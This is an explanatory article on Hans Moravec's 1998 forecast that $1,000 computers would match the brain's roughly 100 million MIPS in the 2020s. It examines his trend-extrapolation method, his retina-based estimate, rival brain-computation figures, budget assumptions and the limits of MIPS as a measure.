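# Extrapolating computing performance to predict when hardware for humanlike robots would arrive

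## The forecast and the method behind it

Hardware forecasters plot a measure of computer speed over time and extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind. He predicted that in the 2020s, a computer fast enough to run a robot with human abilities would cost about as much as an ordinary personal computer. He submitted the forecast in December 1997, and the *Journal of Transhumanism* published it in its first volume in March 1998.

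In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gave two versions of the forecast, on different grounds. He first wrote: "At the present rate, computers suitable for humanlike robots will appear in the 2020s." Later he wrote that a speed of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second, "will then arrive in home computers before 2030". He had estimated that speed by comparing robot vision programs with the human retina.

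The word "then" implies a condition. Moravec expected existing chip-making techniques to last about another decade. He expected a new kind of switch, which exploits the wave behaviour of single electrons, to take over after that and perhaps speed up progress. In 1997 such switches worked mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. The first version of the forecast therefore needs only an existing rate to continue, while the second, which is more definite about the product and the deadline, also depends on a technology that was still confined to the laboratory.

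### Why Moravec asked

Moravec built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a robot that carried a television camera and was controlled remotely by a large computer. The robot took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course, which gave him reason to wonder what a faster computer could do. He later ran the Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial robots that steer by vision.

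Well before his doctorate, Moravec (1976) estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the computers at the main AI laboratories had about a millionth of the human brain's computing power, and he blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He compared AI to flight, where a weak engine requires a superb design but enough power will lift even a roof shingle. He thought AI researchers lacked the computing power to try crude methods first and learn from them, so they were looking for efficient shortcuts that might not exist.

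By 1997 Moravec had added a history of AI's computing power to his argument. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet the machines that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to shrinking budgets. AI laboratories had ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, so their budgets shrank about as fast as prices fell. After 1990 budgets could fall no further, and the power available to a single AI program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Because researchers had, on his account, worked for thirty years with roughly the computing power of an insect, Moravec saw the field's slow progress in those decades as poor evidence about the next ones.

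### Units, and why the line is straight

In his 1999 *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec explained that an instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. Makers of graphics and AI chips usually quote a different unit, FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on decimal-like numbers. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, so anyone comparing a modern chip with Moravec's curve has to explain how they converted them.

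Moravec's forecast tracks price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which he states per $1,000. He did not rely on speed alone because he thought nobody would dedicate a supercomputer to imitating one person, even once it was fast enough. The largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough to match a brain.

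The doubling time is the time in which price-performance doubles. If it stays constant at T years, and if $1,000 buys a speed P₀ today, then t years from now it buys

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ P(t) = log₁₀ P₀ + 0.301 × t/T.

The second equation describes a straight line in t with a slope of 0.301/T, so people who study such trends use a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Steady exponential growth, which curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary scale, becomes a straight line that one can extend with a ruler. A factor of ten (an order of magnitude) takes about 3.3 doublings, and a factor of a thousand takes about ten. Price-performance therefore grows a thousandfold every 20 years if it doubles every two years, and every ten years if it doubles every year.

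Moravec (1998) charted MIPS per $1,000 from 1900 onwards. In the caption, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, he pointed out that the data bend upward even on the logarithmic scale, so the doubling time was shrinking. He put it at two years from the Second World War until about 1980, 18 months in the 1980s, and 12 months in the late 1990s. Over three decades, extending the last stretch as a straight line gives a very different forecast from extending the bend.

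### Moore's law is a narrower claim

Gordon Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, though "Moore's law" is now commonly used for any steady improvement in computers. Packing in more components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but past a certain point too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. Moore observed that it was doubling roughly every year, saw no reason for this to stop within ten years, and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In that year he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of the prediction.

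Moore's law describes component counts, not speed per dollar. The two are related because smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area, as Moore noted. But the speed a buyer gets for $1,000 also depends on how designers use the components, on memory, and on how hard manufacturers compete. Component counts could keep doubling while speed per dollar stalled, or the reverse.

The two curves also begin at different times. Engineers first looked into integrated circuits in the late 1950s, but Moravec's curve starts in 1900 with mechanical calculators and runs through electromechanical machines, vacuum tubes and single transistors before it reaches integrated circuits. The longer record supported his argument that the trend need not end when one more technology reached its limits, since computing had already outlasted several.

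Other measurements only partly support the long view. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2001) also measured performance rather than components, and found that it grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every 19 months. He found perhaps a tenfold improvement over the century before the Second World War, whereas Moravec had estimated a thousandfold gain over hand calculation from 1900 to 1940 alone. Both accounts show the pace jumping around the war, but they differ on whether there was much of a trend before it. The evidence for a "century" of steady progress is therefore weaker than the evidence for the half-century after 1940.

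### The method in five steps

Moravec's procedure can be divided into five steps, although he did not present it that way. Each step rests on an assumption that a critic can challenge independently of the others.

1. Set a target and a budget. Moravec's target was 100 million MIPS, and his budget was about $1,000, because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. This assumes that a single figure for speed, with memory to match, can stand for what a humanlike robot needs.

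2. Choose a measure and collect data. He used MIPS per $1,000 and gathered about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. One has to believe that the same unit can fairly rank a hand-cranked calculator and a microprocessor, and the choice of unit is not innocent: Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put the total improvement since manual computing anywhere between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard.

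3. Fit a trend. A constant doubling time gives a straight line on the logarithmic plot, and a shrinking one gives an upward curve. Either way, the forecaster supposes that the past pace reflects something durable about the industry and not a string of separate lucky breaks.

4. Compute the crossing date, when the fitted curve reaches the target within the budget. The sum is short: count the doublings between today's machine and the target, and multiply by the doubling time. Its answer is only useful if the errors in the target, the data and the fit do not together shift the date by more than the forecaster admits.

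5. Judge whether the trend will last. Moravec thought it would, since engineers had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s and progress had then sped up. Here the assumption is that money and new techniques keep turning up before the old techniques run out. As it happened, Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

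Moravec worked through the fourth step in a simple model he wrote in March 1998 while replying to a critic. In it, a baseline computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing power halves every year. Closing this millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings, so a computer with full human performance arrives in year 20. It would take 30 years if the doubling time were 18 months, and 40 if it were two years.

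These figures show that "the present rate" is vague. Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, at prices of a few thousand dollars. Doubling every year from there reaches the target at the $1,000 budget a little before 2020, and doubling every 18 months reaches it towards 2030, so the 2020s lie between the two. Moravec was more cautious in *Rise of the Robots*. He allowed 30 or 40 years to close the same millionfold gap "at the present pace", although he had just reported that power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, a pace that would close the gap in 20 years. He seems to have discounted the recent acceleration, but he did not explain the difference.

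### The attempt of 1976

Moravec had used the same procedure once before, in a 1976 essay, and the result is a useful warning. He assumed that a million small computers, each somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 that AI laboratories then used, would be enough for human equivalence. He estimated that each cost $1,000, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. The price per electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected the new market for microprocessors to speed this up to a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. With this thousandfold improvement, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain in about 1986.

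Moravec's later figures show how far off this forecast was. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so the 1976 target was under a million MIPS. By his account, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in a cheap personal computer in 1990, and at that price a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS. Four years after the predicted date, hardware at that price was still short of the target by a factor of several hundred or more.

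The acceleration he hoped for explains some of the error, but his starting point seems to explain more. Together, the two sets of figures imply that $1,000 bought hardly more computing in 1990 than in 1976. That cannot be right, so he must have greatly overrated the small machine of 1976. By 1997 he had also raised the target about a hundredfold. The later forecast rests on far more data, drawing on 150 machines, while the earlier one used a short list of prices for transistors, calculators and small computers.

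### A date for the hardware, not for the robot

The 1997 forecast covers only the hardware. "Computers suitable for humanlike robots" could be available for years before anyone knows how to program them, and the extrapolation doesn't estimate how long that would take. Moravec gave other dates for the robots themselves. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040, though the headline gave 2050. Moravec's home page, *Hans Moravec*, included the prediction "Fully intelligent robots before 2050". These dates are somewhere between ten and thirty years after the hardware, which was forecast for the 2020s.

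Moravec did not always distinguish between when the hardware would arrive and when AI would. In the exchange with his critics in 1998, he described himself as working patiently "towards AI around 2020", which is roughly his date for the hardware. He could treat the dates as interchangeable because he believed that a lack of computing power held AI back, and he called computing power "the pacing factor for AI". If that is true, the software will follow soon after the hardware. But this is a separate claim about how research works, and a graph of MIPS per $1,000 cannot support it.

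People challenged that claim from the start. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) is in the Stanford archive, in the directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The commenter doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. The commenter thought existing computers could reach that level if programmed well enough, but allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

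Two decades later the economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected to the choice of examples. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much knowledge a program contains, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress there to follow the price of processors. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher, wrote in the same commentary that speed "is just one necessary condition".

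Moravec conceded to Hanson that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers suddenly receiving a huge amount of computing power, but he held that under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the pace of progress. He also acknowledged in 1999 that greater computing power might not lead to human-level abilities, in which case people would one day find particular human or animal skills that robots still lacked even when their computers matched the whole brain.

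## Setting the target and the budget

Moravec derived his target of 100 million MIPS from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Robot vision programs of the 1990s already did similar work. Biologists also understand the retina unusually well, partly because it lies at the edge of the nervous system, where they can study it in living animals.

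### From the retina to the brain

The light-sensitive cells of the retina pass their signals through other cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image. The signal marks a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a motion). Moravec took the retina's output to be a million such detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

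1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He put the volume of the human brain, about 1,500 cubic centimetres, at 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec's target allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send out 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His hardware target therefore assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together, without imitating each neuron. Programmers had written such programs for the retina's edge and motion detection, but not for most of the brain.

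The factor of 100,000 also depends on what counts as the retina. In 1998 Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The 2009 version of *Rise of the Robots* gives its width as about two centimetres but counts only a tenth of a millimetre of its thickness, the part that holds the image-processing circuitry. That part weighs 0.02 grams, and a 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 75 million MIPS, or 100 million in round numbers. If he had counted the full half-millimetre at the new width, the brain would have been only about 10,000 times larger and the target about 10 million MIPS. Leaving out the light-sensing cells is reasonable, since a robot's camera does their job, but doing so changes the answer by a factor of about eight.

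### Scaling by neurons, columns or volume

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 study of brain emulation, questioned the scaling step in the 1998 commentary to which Hanson also contributed. He pointed out that the retina is unusual nervous tissue because it is highly optimised and repetitive, and has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might fit more computing into the same volume. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The retina has about 10^8, and he estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12.

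His figures make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which lowers Moravec's target to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. He concluded the opposite, that the target might be 10 to 100 times too low.

Sandberg's other calculation gives a target a hundred times Moravec's. He assumed that the neurons of the cortex form columns of about 100 cells and that each column acts as a single unit, which gives about 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 spikes (brief electrical pulses sent by neurons) per second, the cortex handles 10^16 events per second. At one instruction per event, a computer would need 10^10 MIPS.

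Moravec defended volume as the measure, arguing that evolution could as easily have produced two small neurons as one twice the size, using the same material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to have maximised computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He also thought it a mistake to count spikes, because some systems are built in a way that makes a lot of switching produce little useful output: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

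This is a decent argument for preferring volume to neuron count, but it doesn't show that a cubic centimetre of cortex does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec admitted that the error could go in either direction. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed it more densely than other tissue, in which case his target is too high. But evolution may have produced better designs in tissue that, unlike the retina, doesn't have to be transparent, in which case the target is too low. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) leaned towards the target being too high, because he thought evolution and learning had probably optimised a low-level task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought.

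Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules, protein structures inside neurons, might also compute, raising the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the performance of a whole piece of tissue, so his figure already included every mechanism inside it, known or unknown. This is the method's main advantage, but as he said, it holds only if the retina doesn't produce results that nobody yet suspects.

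Carlsmith (2020) gave retina-based estimates less weight for related reasons in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He was unsure how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does, and how closely the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggested higher requirements, though he considered them weak evidence.

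### Chess and memory as cross-checks

Moravec looked to chess for support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched.

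This check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. One thirtieth is the fraction that makes the numbers agree. If the brain were equivalent to 10^10 MIPS, as Sandberg's columns suggested, the same match would imply an efficiency of one part in 3,000, which is also hard to rule out.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that a reprogrammable chip costing $20 could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors, so less than $6,000 of extra hardware would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power. By that estimate, the hardware for human-level AI was already affordable in 1998. Moravec answered that special hardware often loses its advantage quickly, as modem chips did when ordinary processors became fast enough to do their job. But he allowed that a universal computer, one that can run any program, may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised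 one. His target is for a universal computer, so a forecaster who accepts specialised chips could set a lower one.

A robot's computer needs memory as well as speed. Moravec observed that computers had long come with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which lets a machine run through its whole memory in about a second. Buyers kept the ratio steady by spending their next dollar on whichever would help more, speed or memory. The first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed fast but could run only small programs. A later model with the same speed and four megabytes was intolerably slow.

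For the brain, Moravec assumed that most memory lies in the synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each stores about one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the memory target is 100 million megabytes, again one megabyte per MIPS. This match depends on the one-byte figure, which was a rough assumption. Sandberg thought experience with brain models supported it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses ten times as much memory for the whole brain. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synaptic data would have filled 10,000 terabytes, a hundred times Moravec's target. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

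Bostrom argued in 1998 that forecasters could concentrate on speed because memory would almost certainly be no harder to supply. This has not been true for large brain simulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. A robot need not simulate a brain, but a machine that meets Moravec's speed target could still miss his memory target.

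### Other estimates of the brain's computing

Most rival estimates count events in the brain and assign a number of operations to each. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as roughly an upper limit, since it assumes that none of the brain's activity is redundant. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower limit.

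Carlsmith, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. His central calculation starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. At one FLOP per spike, this gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike, to cover learning and the details of transmission, raises the upper end to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Much of the gap between Bostrom's figure and Moravec's comes from the firing rate. With Carlsmith's rates in place of 100 signals per second, Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15, close to Moravec's estimate from the retina.

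Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. Even 10^15 FLOP/s may not be necessary, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way.

Two considerations could raise Carlsmith's range. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one operation per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be more complicated than in the usual models. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running such a network for every neuron would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this limited weight because a smaller network might suffice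 and the researchers were predicting individual spikes very precisely.

The highest targets are for copying a brain's internal workings as well as its abilities, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) studied in *Whole Brain Emulation*. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. A network of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour 10^22, and a model that also includes their chemistry 10^25. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard it as an open question which biological details a faithful emulation requires. A robot that only has to act like a person might need far less computing power.

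AI Impacts found published estimates for the brain ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Eric Drexler's estimate, less than 10^15 FLOP/s, is near the low end. Much as Moravec had, he compared AI programs with the brain regions that do similar tasks. AI Impacts also made an estimate based on how fast the brain passes information around its network. This gave roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, on the untested assumption that brains and computers need the same ratio of communication to arithmetic.

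Newer work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a convenient unit and not as a claim about what would reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18, but it assumes every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Its separate calculation from the brain's storage capacity gives 6.24 × 10^18. Since several recent figures rely on older ones, their agreement is weaker evidence than it might appear.

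Each tenfold difference between targets moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or about five years if price-performance doubles every 18 months. The table shows how far each target would move Moravec's date at that pace and with his budget. The table treats one instruction as one FLOP, which is crude. A conversion used by Grace (2015) makes 100 million MIPS about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a difference equivalent to two or three years of progress at that pace.

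| Source | Basis of the target | Operations per second | Delay relative to Moravec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | None |
| Carlsmith | Probably enough to match performance | 10^15 | 5 years |
| Kurzweil, cited by Grace | Imitating the brain's functions | 10^16 | 10 years |
| Bostrom | Every synaptic signal | 10^17 | 15 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 20 years |
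| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical behaviour of cells | 10^22 | 40 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 55 years |

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 alone covers 20 years, twice the length of the decade that Moravec named.

### How much a robot's brain may cost

The budget affects the date in the same way as the target. If buyers will pay ten times as much, the hardware arrives 3.3 doublings sooner. Bostrom used Moravec's target of 10^14 operations per second but asked when the best supercomputers would reach it, and got 2004 to 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005, at 2.6 × 10^14. Such machines cost around $100 million, or 100,000 times Moravec's budget. Reaching the same performance at that budget would take nearly 17 more doublings. At 12 to 18 months each, that moves Bostrom's dates to about 2021 to 2033, much closer to Moravec's forecast.

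Moravec set his $1,000 budget so that the machine would cost less than a human, but Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, thought the budget was far too low. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for about three years costs 16 cents an hour, while the person it replaces may earn several hundred times as much. She expected someone to build a humanlike AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million, if not sooner, because a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about that much.

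Her two sums assume different working hours. A machine earns $1 million in three years at $50 an hour only if it works about 18 hours a day. At 40 hours a week it earns about $310,000. That is still about 300 times Moravec's budget, so her objection stands. A price of $1,000 makes more sense for a mass-market household robot, which Moravec hoped would drive the field, than for the first machine to compete with a paid worker.

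Raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by the time it takes computing per dollar to double about ten times. That is 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months, or "a bit over a decade" at Grace's estimated pace of a tenfold improvement every four years. She also expressed the budget as an hourly rate. By her 2015 prices, computing at Moravec's target cost about $3 an hour, and it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Kurzweil's target of 10^16 would reach $100 an hour in about 2019, and Sandberg and Bostrom's three targets would reach it between 2027 and 2055.

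In the same 1998 commentary, David Villa argued for paying much more. He wrote that a $20 million supercomputer might be worth buying just to prove that human-level AI was possible, since governments spent far more on testing theories in particle physics. He added that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one for $30 million or $40 million might exceed it and could help design cheaper and better machines.

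Moravec replied that the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because a computer that size needs continuing support. He added that too few people saw a need for AI or believed it would work. Computing power also rises only in proportion to spending, while it grows exponentially over time. In his simple model of 1998, ten researchers with computers costing $10 million a year each get enough power in year 14, while a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get it in year 20. Spending a hundred times more per machine saves only six or seven years, and he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by year 14.

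Even proportional returns may be optimistic. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Delays in passing data between them held the program to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation. The budget covers only the computer that runs the robot, but Moravec expected manufacturers to train the robot's software on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful.

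### How Moravec's own forecast moved

Moravec changed his target, budget and date several times. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at a target of 10^12 operations per second. Colleagues found this far too pessimistic, because many of them thought existing computers were fast enough. He believed that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

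By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a programme. He thought an effort like the weapons laboratories' could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. The hardware part of this forecast was fairly accurate. Bostrom reported that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. But AI researchers generally couldn't use such machines.

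Moravec first raised the target in the mid-1980s, while working on his book *Mind Children*. He introduced the retina comparison and scaled it up by neuron count, a method Sandberg later suggested, to get 10^13. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had reached 10^13 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Lowering the price to $10,000 takes about nine doublings in performance per dollar, or 14 years at 18 months each, which would have met the forecast in about 2018.

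For his next book, *Robot*, he switched from neuron count to volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the target to 10^14, and he also cut the budget to $1,000. Together the changes made the goal a hundred times harder, which should have delayed it by about ten years at 18 months per doubling. He still gave a date of about 2030, because the cost of computing was falling faster in his newer data.

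In the 2009 version of *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec kept the same target and estimated that home computers ran at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what they needed. He expected them to reach the target in 20 or 30 years, between about 2028 and 2038. The 1999 version had implied almost the same dates. Grace took the later article to mean that costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, though she knew of no evidence for a slowdown. Moravec's own figures do suggest one. Personal computers went from 100 MIPS in 1997 to 10,000 in 2008, doubling about every 20 months, compared with every 12 months in his report for the late 1990s.

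## Choosing a performance measure and assembling the data

Moravec published the figures behind his curve, so others could check them. The table that accompanies Moravec's essay has about 130 rows, somewhat fewer than the 150 machines in the title of his chart. Each row lists a machine, its year, its price, the same price in 1997 dollars, its memory and its speed in MIPS. These four rows span the whole period:

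| Machine | Year | Price | In 1997 dollars | Memory (megabytes) | MIPS | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand | 1892 | $8,500 | $142,000 | 0.000095 | 0.000000012 | 8.4 × 10^-11 |
| IBM 704 | 1955 | $2 million | $10.3 million | 0.035 | 0.054 | 5.2 × 10^-6 |
| DEC VAX 11/780 | 1977 | $200,000 | $464,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.0022 |
| Gateway G6-200 | 1997 | $2,950 | $2,950 | 64 | 350 | 119 |

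The last column is the speed divided by the 1997 price in thousands of dollars. For the Gateway, a desktop computer, that is 350 ÷ 2.95, or about 119. By this measure a dollar bought 1.4 trillion times as much computing in 1997 as it did from a clerk in 1892.

Some entries are notional. A clerk has no list price, so the $8,500 presumably stands for the cost of employing one. The table also includes the Analytical Engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never built, with a date of 1910 and a price of $1 million. Only 13 rows predate 1940, while about a third are from 1990 or later. The Gateway is the only machine from 1997, so the end of the curve, where the extrapolation begins, depends on it alone.

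### Which machine, and at what price

Machines from the same year can differ widely in value. In 1984 a Macintosh gave 18 times as many MIPS per dollar as a VAX 11/785, a minicomputer that cost $200,000. That is about four doublings, or six years of progress at 18 months per doubling. By 1994 the best machine in the table was only about four times better value than the worst. Moravec attributed this narrowing to competition, which drove out machines that performed poorly for their price.

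His selection of machines probably explains some of the curve's steepness too. Up to 1990 the table mixes supercomputers, minicomputers and home computers, but from 1991 it contains only desktop machines that sold for less than $10,000. Small computers were already better value than large ones in the late 1970s, so some of the gain between then and the 1990s comes from switching to a different kind of machine.

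For a budget of $1,000, cheap machines are the right ones to track, but they may be too small for the job. The Commodore 64 of 1982 gave 11 times as many MIPS per dollar as that year's Sun-2 workstation, but had one twenty-fourth of the memory. Nordhaus, an economist who measured two centuries of progress in computing, summarised each period by its median machine. This reduces the influence of unusual bargains, though the result still depends on which machines are in the sample. He also found that an IBM supercomputer with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell personal computer, partly because the Dell was two years newer.

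List prices are useful because manufacturers published them, but many users never paid them. Moravec's table lists the DEC KL-10 at $500,000, but the manufacturer gave one to the Stanford AI laboratory. Most users of early computers rented time on them, so the engineer Kenneth Knight recorded how many seconds of computer time a dollar would rent, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses his data. Nordhaus converted purchase prices into a cost per calculation by assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, a 10 percent interest rate and 10 percent annual depreciation, and he added operating costs where he could.

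A forecaster must also decide whether to price the processor or the whole computer. In Nordhaus's example from late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer containing it cost $809. Using only the chip's price would make the speed per dollar nearly four times as high. The whole computer is the fairer basis for Moravec's budget, because a robot's processor also needs memory, a power supply and connections to the rest of the machine.

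The choice of inflation index has little effect on the estimated rate of progress. Moravec multiplied 1892 prices by about 17 and 1977 prices by 2.3, which are small corrections beside a trillionfold change. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion between 1850 and 2006 relative to prices in general, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. Because this tenfold difference builds up over a century and a half, it raises the annual rate only from 19.1 to 20.6 percent. Moravec's economic argument compares a machine with a human worker, which is a reason to prefer wages. But he also sets a budget of $1,000, and a general price index keeps the purchasing power of that sum constant.

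Official price indexes for computers are a poor substitute for either. American government statisticians estimated a computer's quality from its components and features rather than by timing it on a set of tasks. Their inflation-adjusted price for personal computers halved about every 29 months between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing halved about every 14 months between 1990 and 2002. He attributed part of the gap to the slower fall in prices of disk drives, software and other parts that do no computing.

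### What a MIPS measures

Taken literally, a processor's MIPS rating is its clock rate in millions of cycles per second, divided by the average number of cycles per instruction. In the 2002 draft of his study, Nordhaus compared this with rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. MIPS counts every instruction equally, even though a division takes more work than an addition and an operation on a long number achieves more than the same operation on a short one.

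Sandberg made a similar complaint in the 1998 commentary that Hanson opened. He wrote that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark (the test program used to rate a machine) and on the processor's architecture. A processor with a few dozen simple instructions may need to run more of them to finish a job than one with several hundred, many of them complex, so its count per second can exaggerate how much it gets done. Sandberg thought MIPS worked well enough for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it meant much across very different ones. He accepted it because he had nothing better and expected the estimates to be good only to an order of magnitude.

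Moravec replied that MIPS was just a convenient notation. For recent machines, he had converted scores from standard sets of test programs rather than counting instructions. He took one point on the SPEC-92 test as 1 MIPS, one point on SPEC-95 as 40 MIPS, and one point on MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. These tests exercise a computer's memory as well as its arithmetic, so he thought they represented the speed that most programs achieve. Their results usually agreed to within a factor of two.

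Engineers conventionally rate the VAX 11/780 at 1 MIPS, and Moravec uses that rating in his table. His target of 100 million MIPS is therefore equivalent to the performance of 100 million VAXes, regardless of which instructions the machine uses.

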